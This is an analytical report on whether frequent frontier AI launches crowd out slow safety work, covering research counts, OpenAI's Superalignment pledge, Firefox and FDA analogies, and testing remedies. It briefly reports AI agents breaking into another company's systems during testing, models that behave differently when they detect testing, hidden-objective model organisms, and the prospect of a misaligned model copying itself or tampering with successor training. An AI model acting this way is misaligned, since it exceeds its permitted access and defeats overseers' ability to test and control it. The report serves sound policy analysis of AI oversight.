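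The table shows seven of the categories. Work on human feedback looks for better ways to train models on people's judgements. Robustness means that a model behaves acceptably when inputs are unusual or hostile. Control research tries to prevent a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned. Multi-agent safety deals with risks that arise when AI systems interact.

| Category | Papers | Share | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
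|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | 39% | Fewer offensive replies | Fewer prohibited outputs | Much more helpful models |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Little with customers, more with recruits | May ease compliance or invite new rules | Indirect |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Fewer embarrassing failures | Needed for high-risk uses | Opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Supports safety claims | Increasingly required | Some lessons for building models |
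| Model organisms | 1 | 1% | May alarm the public | May invite rules and liability | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Hard to know whom to blame | Hard to write rules for | Helps agents cooperate |
| Control | 0 | 0% | Little publicity value | No relevant rules | Little, beyond allowing wider use |

The other ten papers were about power-seeking, honesty, unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and designs that are safe from the start.

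Companies' incentives explain the largest category of their safety research well. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make assistants far more helpful. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour the parts of this work that pay off quickly. They were less optimistic about ideas that need years of research, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

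Frequent launches don't explain the gaps well, because most of these papers came out before releases sped up. Some of the gaps have innocent explanations. AI control was a new idea, and Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that used the term in their sense. Google DeepMind had published work on how AI systems cooperate, but their search didn't cover it.

A count of papers is also a rough measure of effort, since a short paper counts as much as one that took a large team a year. Companies have good reasons to keep some research private, especially on robustness, where publishing could help attackers. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out work on models already in use, so their count can't show whether companies neglected monitoring.

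### Why was there so much interpretability research?

Almost a quarter of the papers were about interpretability, even though it had little use in products at the time. None of the three incentives looks strong enough to explain this. Customers rarely notice such work, and a company might even worry that progress would encourage governments to demand that it explain how its models reach decisions.

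Companies may do interpretability research partly because it is easy to publish. It gives attackers little help, and researchers can do much of it on smaller models. Impressive results also help a company recruit technical staff. But these advantages were available to all three companies, and most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues attribute 12 to it, out of a total they give as 19 in one place and 17 in another. Without those 12, interpretability would account for only about 10% of the remaining papers.

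Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may be the reason, and the concentration in one company supports this. They left company values out of their main analysis because they couldn't tell how values would affect the choice between categories, but here the effect seems to have been large. A company whose leaders care about a subject can evidently fund research on it for years without needing it for a launch.

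### Research before and after deployment

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of research, including work on models that people already use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI written at five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They used keywords and then an AI model to identify 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. An AI model sorted each of the 1,178 into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. For most comparisons, they divided credit for a paper by authorship, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half a paper.

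Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Within that research, the companies focused increasingly on alignment and on testing and evaluation, most of which happens before deployment, and less on bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for risks that arise in use, such as misinformation, medical and financial applications, and false statements. Only 4% of company papers dealt with any of these. After adjusting for authorship, they found just six company papers on behavioural matters such as flattery and persuasion, and none on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. Researchers can study effects like these only by following users for a long time.

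Companies' focus on pre-launch safety research is what we would expect if launches drew effort towards it, but there are other explanations that don't depend on how often a company launches. Strauss and colleagues mainly blame commercial incentives, because a company that studies the harm its product does may be helping people sue it. They also point to the influence of people worried about existential risk, who tend to see the model itself as the danger. In the same years, companies were also adopting safety frameworks that require tests before deployment.

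Universities are a useful comparison because they have no products to launch. Only 6% of their papers dealt with the same risks, compared with 4% of the companies' papers. A likely obstacle for academics is that they can't see how people use the models. Companies have those records, so that obstacle doesn't apply to them, but the small difference is still a reason not to attribute the whole gap to launches.

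The method also exaggerates the shift somewhat, because it counts all alignment papers as pre-deployment, including several on flattery and persuasion. Keyword searches miss papers that use other words, 92 papers had no abstract, and the sample probably undercounts Meta's work. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, which has the opposite effect because system cards contain much of the testing that companies do for launches.

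Published research has also become a less reliable guide to what companies study. The number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding back results for competitive reasons. Delaney and colleagues' data end in July 2024 and Strauss and colleagues' in March 2025, so neither count covers more recent research.

### Did the neglected subjects stay neglected?

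Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would continue to neglect research on model organisms, which are deliberately faulty models. They thought the research offered little commercial benefit and could alarm the public or create legal liability. They added that Anthropic, which had pioneered the approach, might continue the work anyway.

Anthropic continued this work with *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. OpenAI also used this approach in its 2025 study of emergent misalignment. Research on such models continued in 2026.

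It would take a new count to show how large a share of company research the subject now has, but these examples suggest that the prediction was wrong for at least two of the three companies. One reason may be that model organisms turned out to be more useful than Delaney and colleagues expected. A company that fine-tunes its products needs to know whether training on one bad example can spoil a model's behaviour elsewhere, and researchers need models with known faults to check that their auditing tools work.

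Release schedules don't seem to have slowed research on model organisms. This research spread in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both speeding up their releases. However, it may be easy to fit into a short schedule, because researchers can often make a model organism by briefly fine-tuning an existing model. Its growth is therefore weak evidence about how release schedules affect studies that take a year.

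The prediction that control research would grow has been more accurate. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were monitoring their own agents and inviting outsiders to attack the monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026 after the break-in at Hugging Face, includes plans to secure the company's research environments and expand monitoring of models' written reasoning. In November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to take more interest in control if outside researchers showed it was promising, but real incidents probably did more to persuade them.

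Most tools and announcements like these would not appear in a count of research papers. Two of the three latest items on OpenAI's page in early November, Control Room and a report on community safety with new protections for teenagers, were about systems in use. A company could therefore be doing more about deployed models while its published research still focused heavily on testing before launch.

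### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

Safety researchers also need computing power, and OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to provide it in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company announced a team, led by Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem and promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over that period. The team's plans included deliberately training misaligned models to test whether OpenAI's methods could catch them.

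The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them. According to Goldman (2024), their work would become part of the company's broader research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers request extra capacity in between, but its leaders routinely refused the team's requests. One source said the shortage had prevented the team from trying its more ambitious ideas.

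OpenAI never told the team whether its promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1 or 2% a year at first and most of it at the end. Getting less than 20% in ten months therefore does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The repeated refusals are stronger evidence, because they suggest that OpenAI gave the team's work low priority even when the team asked for much less than the full amount.

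The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, since it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and 1,000 by 2027, the promised 20 units would be 2% of the total.

OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that its 2023 commitment of 20% of its computing power had always applied to safety work across the company, and that it was keeping the commitment. The 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute, but it dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligent AI and described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. Counting ordinary product safety towards the 20% would therefore be a loose reading of the announcement.

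Leike complained about products in general, and frequent launches probably didn't cause the team's shortage of computing power. OpenAI made only two major releases while the team existed, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and they were 27 weeks apart. A slower schedule might not have fixed the shortage.

Internal politics may have mattered more. Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to computing power got worse after that, and that the team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue its case. Another said the problems had existed from the beginning.

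Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to raise its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn describes this as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. This is some of the clearest evidence that OpenAI's leaders chose to organise safety work around models they were about to release. They defended this as the better way to learn.

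OpenAI also lost people who could do the slower work, and giving a team more computers does little good if its experienced researchers have gone. By August 2024, according to Fortune (2024), the researchers who had left included Collin Burns and Steven Bills, who had each been first author on a well-known OpenAI safety paper from 2023.

A company could keep a fast release schedule and still give its safety researchers more computing power if it accepted slower or more limited service for customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. New capabilities arrive on the same dates if the extra power for safety comes from customers, but later if it comes from capability research, which gives safety researchers more time and makes customers wait longer for better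 services. In one scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and moving computing power from customers to safety research lowers that to 51%. The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, but companies do face this choice about where to take the computing power from.

OpenAI has since shown that it will use a large amount of computing for safety. In August, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a job which used to take 100 units of computing now takes about 120. This overhead is measured against the original job, so its resemblance to the earlier 20% is a coincidence. The monitoring also responds to dangers that OpenAI has already seen in its own systems, whereas the Superalignment team was preparing for models that did not yet exist.

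## Does releasing often make AI safer or less safe?

OpenAI organises much of its safety work around launches partly because it believes that releasing models makes later ones safer. Under this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, the company releases systems in steps and fixes problems that appear in real use. This works best for faults that people notice quickly and the company can undo, and is much less reassuring for rare or irreversible harm. In October 2026, David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote that the time for trial and error was over.

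### OpenAI's case for frequent releases

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of AI progress. On the first, AI will jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, so developers should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to justify. OpenAI took this view in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects a long series of gradually improving systems, and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

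The first advantage of releasing often is that less changes each time. If a company releases a model every month instead of every year, staff can more easily work out what caused a new problem. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI says it wants to gain experience with weaker systems to avoid having only "one shot to get it right".

The argument that frequent releases make AI safer assumes that a small gain in ability brings a small gain in danger. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the attack 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Each improvement might look modest on a test of single steps, but together they take the model from usually failing at the whole attack to usually succeeding.

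OpenAI also expects to find faults earlier. It wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. For example, if a fault appears once in a million conversations, a test of 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it, while 100 million conversations after launch would include it about 100 times.

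But the company learns from those 100 cases only if someone recognises one of them. OpenAI took about three days to recognise GPT-4o's flattery, which affected many users and was easy to see. Anthropic took 72 days to find a single false police tip. Real use can expose more faults than laboratory testing but still leave most rare ones undiscovered.

A third advantage of frequent releases is faster fixes. OpenAI offers its most capable models through its own services, so it can watch for misuse and keep adjusting its safeguards. When releases are frequent, developers can also fix a problem that requires retraining in the next model, within weeks. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive acknowledges that the company will make mistakes but promises to "learn quickly and course-correct".

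This is a better argument for frequent repairs than for frequent gains in capability. A company could update its filters every week and release a more capable model once a year. OpenAI ended the GPT-4o episode by returning to an older version, which required no new model. The argument also depends on repairs undoing the damage. Restoring an old model stops further harm, but it doesn't recover stolen data or erase what someone has learned about building a weapon.

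Frequent releases also spread the work of building tests across more models. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had therefore built automated tests that could keep up, while experts continued to do "deep dives" to check that those tests measured the right things. OpenAI published this in the same month as the reports that some testers had only days to test its models.

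Suppose a test takes 1,000 hours of staff time to build and 20 hours to run. If it stays useful for ten releases, it takes an average of 120 hours per release. If it becomes too easy for the models after two, the average is 520. METR had to build harder tasks in 2026 because its old ones had become too easy for the best models, so 120 hours may be optimistic for tests of dangerous abilities. Tests of whether a model follows a fixed policy, such as one on harassment, may last longer.

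Finally, OpenAI argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt. People can experience the benefits and problems for themselves, and governments can write rules while the stakes are relatively low. Altman writes that "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time" and calls iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI has figured out.

Early releases let society start adapting sooner, but frequent releases don't slow the technology down. By the time California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, OpenAI had released nine top models, starting with GPT-4. Legislators might have taken even longer if they had never seen the products, but the technology still changed several times before their rules applied.

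### The limits OpenAI accepts

Iterative deployment doesn't have to be fast. In 2023, OpenAI said it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it, and that future systems might need longer. It also described releasing systems gradually to more and more people. A company could do both and still launch only one model a year.

OpenAI also accepts that learning from release has limits. It wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. Its later post on safety and alignment lists alternatives to a general release, such as testing a dangerous model in a secure setting, limiting it to trusted users, or releasing tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

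The clearest limit on learning from releases is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which doesn't rely on waiting for a first failure before addressing severe harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. One criterion for tracking a risk closely is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. According to a footnote, past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

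Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in the 2025 post. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Frequent launches would make that standard especially hard to meet, because a six-month study can't produce evidence in time for a decision due in three weeks.

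### Robinson's objection and OpenAI's reply

Robinson's essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, appeared in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped draft its safety framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson writes that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the necessary care. The essay calls for more safety expertise and research before companies develop more capable systems.

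Robinson accepts that trial and error helped OpenAI succeed, but objects that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow in scale as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

A simple calculation shows how this argument relates to OpenAI's. Suppose a fault causes r incidents a day, each doing harm h. If the company takes D days to notice the fault and F days to fix it, the total harm is

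H = h × r × (D + F).

OpenAI's case is mostly about reducing D and F, the times to notice and fix a fault, while Robinson is worried about h, the harm per incident. Both can be right. If experience halves the time to notice and fix a fault but each incident becomes ten times as harmful, total harm still rises fivefold. And if the first incident is a catastrophe, it no longer matters how quickly the company would have fixed the fault.

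Recent events fit Robinson's description. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a chatbot that flattered people, and in 2026 its agents broke into another company's systems. Two cases don't establish a trend, though. Companies now give agents tools that chatbots didn't have, and they may also be disclosing more of what goes wrong.

The Hugging Face break-in also fits poorly into an argument about launches, because it happened during testing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue in tests. Delaying a model's public release wouldn't prevent such an accident, and could even lead the company to use a dangerous model internally for longer. A hurried schedule could still contribute if it left staff too little time to secure the test environment.

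By August, OpenAI had concluded from the break-in that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Before the incident, its monitoring had focused on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that suspicious activity is a false alarm, OpenAI now expects them to pause it. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs.

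In reply to Robinson, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, reports that OpenAI also said it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

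OpenAI had some evidence for this reply. In the week of the essay, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's safety tests, which shows that a company with a fast schedule can still cancel a release. But existing tests could detect that fault, and many of the new protections came after the July break-in. Robinson could reasonably describe those protections as another example of finding a problem and then improving the guardrails.

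Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants. In an essay quoted in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026), Robinson says releases should have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". OpenAI had already cited nuclear power and aerospace in 2025 as models for its layered defences. Robinson and OpenAI therefore agree on using layers, and disagree more about how long it takes to build them well.

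Time matters because layers of safeguards help most when they fail independently. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If there is also a 1% chance that a shared mistake, such as a faulty network setting, disables all three, the overall failure rate rises to about 1.1%, or 11 times as high. A fourth safeguard hardly helps if the same mistake would disable it too. Finding such mistakes takes the kind of planning that Robinson says OpenAI neglects.

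The nuclear power and aviation industries also used trial and error, learning from accidents how to make their technology safer. But their accidents were usually local, and operators could often stop using a plant or type of aircraft while investigators worked out what had happened. AI companies can similarly take a hosted model offline, but they can't withdraw every downloaded copy of a model.

### What happened when Firefox sped up

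Software companies have also had to choose how often to release, and researchers have measured some of the results. Mozilla used to leave a year or more between major versions of its web browser, Firefox. Firefox 4 came out in March 2011, 14 months after version 3.6. Starting with Firefox 5 that June, Mozilla released a major version about every six weeks.

*Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal, Zou and colleagues, 2012) compared 86 versions of Mozilla's browser from 2010 and 2011, before and after the change. These included 25 alphas and 25 betas, which are early versions for testing, and seven major releases. The study used crash reports and Mozilla's bug database to measure how often the browser crashed, how long it ran before crashing, and how many bugs turned up after release.

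Under the faster schedule, users didn't experience significantly more bugs after release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster. But when the browser crashed, it did so sooner after the user opened it, and Mozilla fixed a smaller proportion of the reported bugs. The time to fix a bug is measured only for bugs that get fixed, so a team can look faster if it fixes the easy ones and leaves the hard ones.

The study compares Firefox before and after its release schedule changed, but Firefox's code, its users and their computers also changed in those two years, so the schedule may not explain every difference. With only seven major releases, one unusually good or bad version could also have skewed the results.

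In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams, Khomh and colleagues (2015) analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 test cases, most of them manual, from 2006 to 2012. The runs covered five major releases on the old schedule and nine on the new one. The researchers then checked their interpretation with a Mozilla quality engineer.

On Mozilla's old schedule, testers ran the whole test suite for a release. On the new one, they ran a narrower set of tests and examined the riskiest features and recent changes more deeply. Testing became more continuous, with smaller surges before each release, but also more focused on deadlines. Mozilla found it harder to maintain a large community of volunteer testers and had to rely more on contractors.

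This is close to the effect critics fear in AI, that companies will keep up the urgent tests and do fewer of the others. The finding also comes from one organisation that changed its schedule, so it is better evidence than a comparison between different companies. However, narrower testing didn't lead to significantly more bugs after release in the earlier study. Choosing tests by risk can be sensible if testers know where the risk is.

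Mozilla released a new version about every six weeks but tested each one for about 12 weeks. Each version spent about six weeks in development, then six weeks in each of two public test channels. Two versions were therefore in testing at any time, so Mozilla needed enough people to test both.

Browsers differ from AI models in ways that make frequent releases easier to defend. A crash is obvious, and Firefox can report it automatically. Mozilla can usually fix a fault with an update, although a security hole may let an attacker steal data before then. Mozilla's old tests also remain useful, since a browser should still display a page correctly six weeks later. Some AI models change their behaviour when they detect that they are being tested, which Firefox doesn't do.

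### What happened when drug reviewers had deadlines

Research on drug reviews has looked at the effects of deadlines, not of frequent releases. Under a 1992 US law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return, the FDA aims to finish most reviews by set deadlines. Critics feared that reviewers would rush their decisions as a deadline approached.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drug approvals bunched up in the weeks just before review deadlines. It then compared the later safety record of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with that of drugs approved at other times.

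| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that if 2% of the other drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons, about 10% of those approved just before a deadline would be. The interval is very wide because safety withdrawals are rare. With the same 2% baseline, the true figure could be anywhere from under 3% to about 36%.

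The FDA disputed the data behind the study, so the exact odds ratios deserve less weight than their direction. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and colleagues, 2012) again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems, including withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines might interfere with discussion late in a review.

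Difficult drugs might take longer to review and also turn out to be more dangerous, which would produce a similar pattern without any rushing. But the comparison group in the 2008 study included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken even longer to review. If difficulty were the whole explanation, those drugs should have raised the group's rate of problems. This makes rushed decisions a more plausible cause, although the FDA didn't assign approval dates at random.

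The lesson for AI is mainly about fixed dates rather than how often a company releases, since a company that launches once a year can still rush its final decision, and one that launches every month can delay a launch when the tests need more time. Given the bunching of approvals, one sign to look for is many safety sign-offs in the last few days before a launch. An equivalent study of AI would need the date of each sign-off and a count of later faults, but companies rarely publish either.

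Deadlines could do more damage in AI than in drug review. A drug company has normally finished its main clinical trials before the FDA's review period begins, so the deadline shortens the review but not the trials. An AI launch date can shorten the tests themselves. However, an AI company sets its own launch date and can change it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

| | Firefox | US drugs | Frontier AI |
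|---|---|---|---|
| Can the maker undo a fault? | Usually, with an update | It can withdraw the drug but not reverse injuries | It can withdraw a hosted model, but not downloaded copies or a model's past actions |
| Do test methods stay valid? | Mostly | Yes, though each drug needs its own trials | Models can outgrow tests within months |
| Must an outsider approve the release? | No | Yes, the FDA | Generally no, though governments have delayed some launches |

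The last row matters because an outside regulator can require a study that the developer would rather skip. This isn't a complete solution, since the FDA had that power and its deadlines were still linked to safety problems. But it does mean that the company that profits from a launch doesn't make the decision alone.

### When frequent release helps

Frequent release is most useful when a company can learn from one model before it launches the next. If a fault takes six months to discover, the company may already have launched two more flagship models with the same fault. Releasing faster without finding faults faster increases the number of models launched with the fault. A company therefore benefits from releasing more often only if its monitoring, and the staff who act on it, can keep pace.

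Discovering a fault through public use is also reasonable only if the fault does little harm before the company fixes it. Overcautious filters, factual errors and an irritating tone generally qualify. Users complain quickly about an overcautious filter, for example, and the company can adjust it the same day. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is less suitable because it may take months to appear and may not end when the company changes the model. Help with a biological weapon is even less suitable, since one success could kill thousands of people.

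Small steps help only if the company tracks how they add up. Testers can do this by comparing each model with the last one they studied thoroughly, and by repeating the thorough study when the total change becomes large. They also have to replace tests that have become too easy for the models, even when the old ones would be quicker to run.

A company can meet more of these conditions if it limits the first release. With a small group of vetted users, it can monitor a larger share of what they do, and a fault reaches fewer people before someone notices it. But the group has to resemble later users. Professional security researchers may reveal how well a model finds software flaws, but they are unlikely to show how it treats a lonely teenager.

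## Can safety work be separated from launch dates?

A company can release models often and still protect slow safety work if the launch date doesn't determine when that work happens. Companies and regulators have begun to try this in several ways, from minimum testing times to outside evaluators who work inside the company for months. Most of these remedies are too new to have much of a track record.

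### Minimum testing times

The simplest remedy is to guarantee testers a minimum period with each model. Under the EU's code of practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of severe risks. Outside evaluators usually get much less. Among the 14 pre-launch tests covered earlier whose length is public, only the private red teams that tested GPT-5.6 Sol had 20 business days or more. They would have had only about 17 if OpenAI had released the model to everyone on June 26 instead of starting with a limited preview.

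If a company releases a flagship model every ten weeks, a four-week test takes 40% of that time. The company could release models less often, or it could start developing the next model while evaluators test the current one. Mozilla overlapped development and testing in this way for Firefox. Overlapping keeps both the release schedule and the testing time, but it requires more testers.

A minimum testing period also has to specify which version of the model must be available when the period begins. Otherwise, a company could give testers an early checkpoint, wait 20 business days and launch a model with different safeguards. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for 18 days, but to the launch versions for only the last seven. Even 20 business days is only half the length of the eight-week laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran.

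### Tests triggered by time or progress

A company can also schedule tests by how much its models have improved. The first versions of the best-known safety frameworks measured this by effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. Anthropic's 2023 framework required tests after every fourfold increase or every three months, whichever came first. OpenAI's set the interval at a twofold increase. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

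If effective compute grows by a factor of G and a company tests after every k-fold increase, the number of rounds is

log G / log k, rounded down.

For 64-fold growth, that means six rounds at OpenAI's interval, three at Anthropic's and two at Google's.

Training compute is a less reliable trigger for testing when models improve in other ways. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that companies were turning to methods such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A model can become much more capable this way without a large new training run, so a rule based on training compute might never require a test. With a time limit, the model would still be due for one.

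But a time limit can become another deadline that crowds out slow work. In October 2024, Anthropic extended its limit from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval would have led its teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. This is unusually direct support for the idea that frequent deadlines have this effect, although these deadlines came from Anthropic's own safety rules, not its launches.

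AI also progresses more in six months than it used to. Through 2025, METR's time horizons grew a little less than twofold every six months. At the 2026 rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 3.2-fold in the same time. An interval set in months therefore has to be shortened as progress speeds up if it is to catch the same amount of change.

### Companies can rewrite their own schedules

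Companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 companies' frameworks and compared successive versions commitment by commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, when a commitment applied, how strongly it bound the company or how the company had to respond to a result.

Zhu then checked whether readers could learn about each material change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. In the eight revisions that had such an account and no marked-up text, there were 392 material changes:

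| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only which commitment or group of commitments had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure of 64% "silent" changes combines the last two rows. Excluding newly added commitments, 75% of the material changes across 12 revisions weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework.

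Some of the changes affect slow safety work directly. Google DeepMind's second framework listed what its monitoring after launch would draw on, while the third mentions the monitoring but omits the list. Under a footnote OpenAI added to its 2025 framework, models derived from one below its "High" risk threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures. None of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the footnote. The rule could spare a company that releases many small variants a lot of repeated work, but it depends on the original assessment still being valid.

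Zhu also found that companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. The study classified 70% of weakening changes as silent, compared with 52% of strengthening changes. But that gap nearly disappears if partly announced changes don't count as silent, so companies may just describe weakened commitments more vaguely. AI models did the first round of classification, and nobody classified the changes independently of Zhu. The study also counts a minor change of wording about scope the same as the loss of a promise to pause.

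Even a stable framework may not commit a company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, so an outsider could not tell when a company would have to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause and explained the change at length.

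### Regular reviews of the whole company

A periodic review, such as Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, covers all the models a company is using, on dates that don't depend on any one launch. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR had worked on several reviews of the company's Risk Reports over the previous year. METR's own two assessment exercises in 2026 began in February and August.

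A regular review suits slow studies because it gives them a deadline they can meet. A trial that takes eight weeks to run and several more to analyse would miss most launches, but it could be ready for a review six months away. The review is also a regular chance to check how far small improvements have added up.

The disadvantage of periodic reviews is that new models have to wait for them. If reviews start every 26 weeks, a model released at a random time waits an average of 13 weeks for the next one, and its maker may have replaced it as the flagship by then. Periodic reviews therefore can't replace pre-launch tests. They also don't affect a release unless someone at the company acts on the results.

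### Why launch tests miss internal use

Companies use their newest models internally on a large scale before customers get them. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent harm from internal use.

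Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why testing only the final checkpoint isn't enough. A misaligned model could start running copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which an evaluator can't check just by sending questions to the finished model.

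The break-in at Hugging Face is a real example, since it happened during testing. It also led to the discovery of an older problem. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. Testers at launch would have found this only if they had thought to check the training records.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models in their own research. This would bring internal use under the same checks as a launch, and let the public see how capable the models doing AI research are. But it would also give companies a new reason to launch quickly, because each delay would hold up their research as well as their sales.

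### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months and can examine how it trains, tests and uses its models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting such evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei compared the arrangement with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, and wanted the evaluators to check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and assess training methods as well as finished models.

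Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

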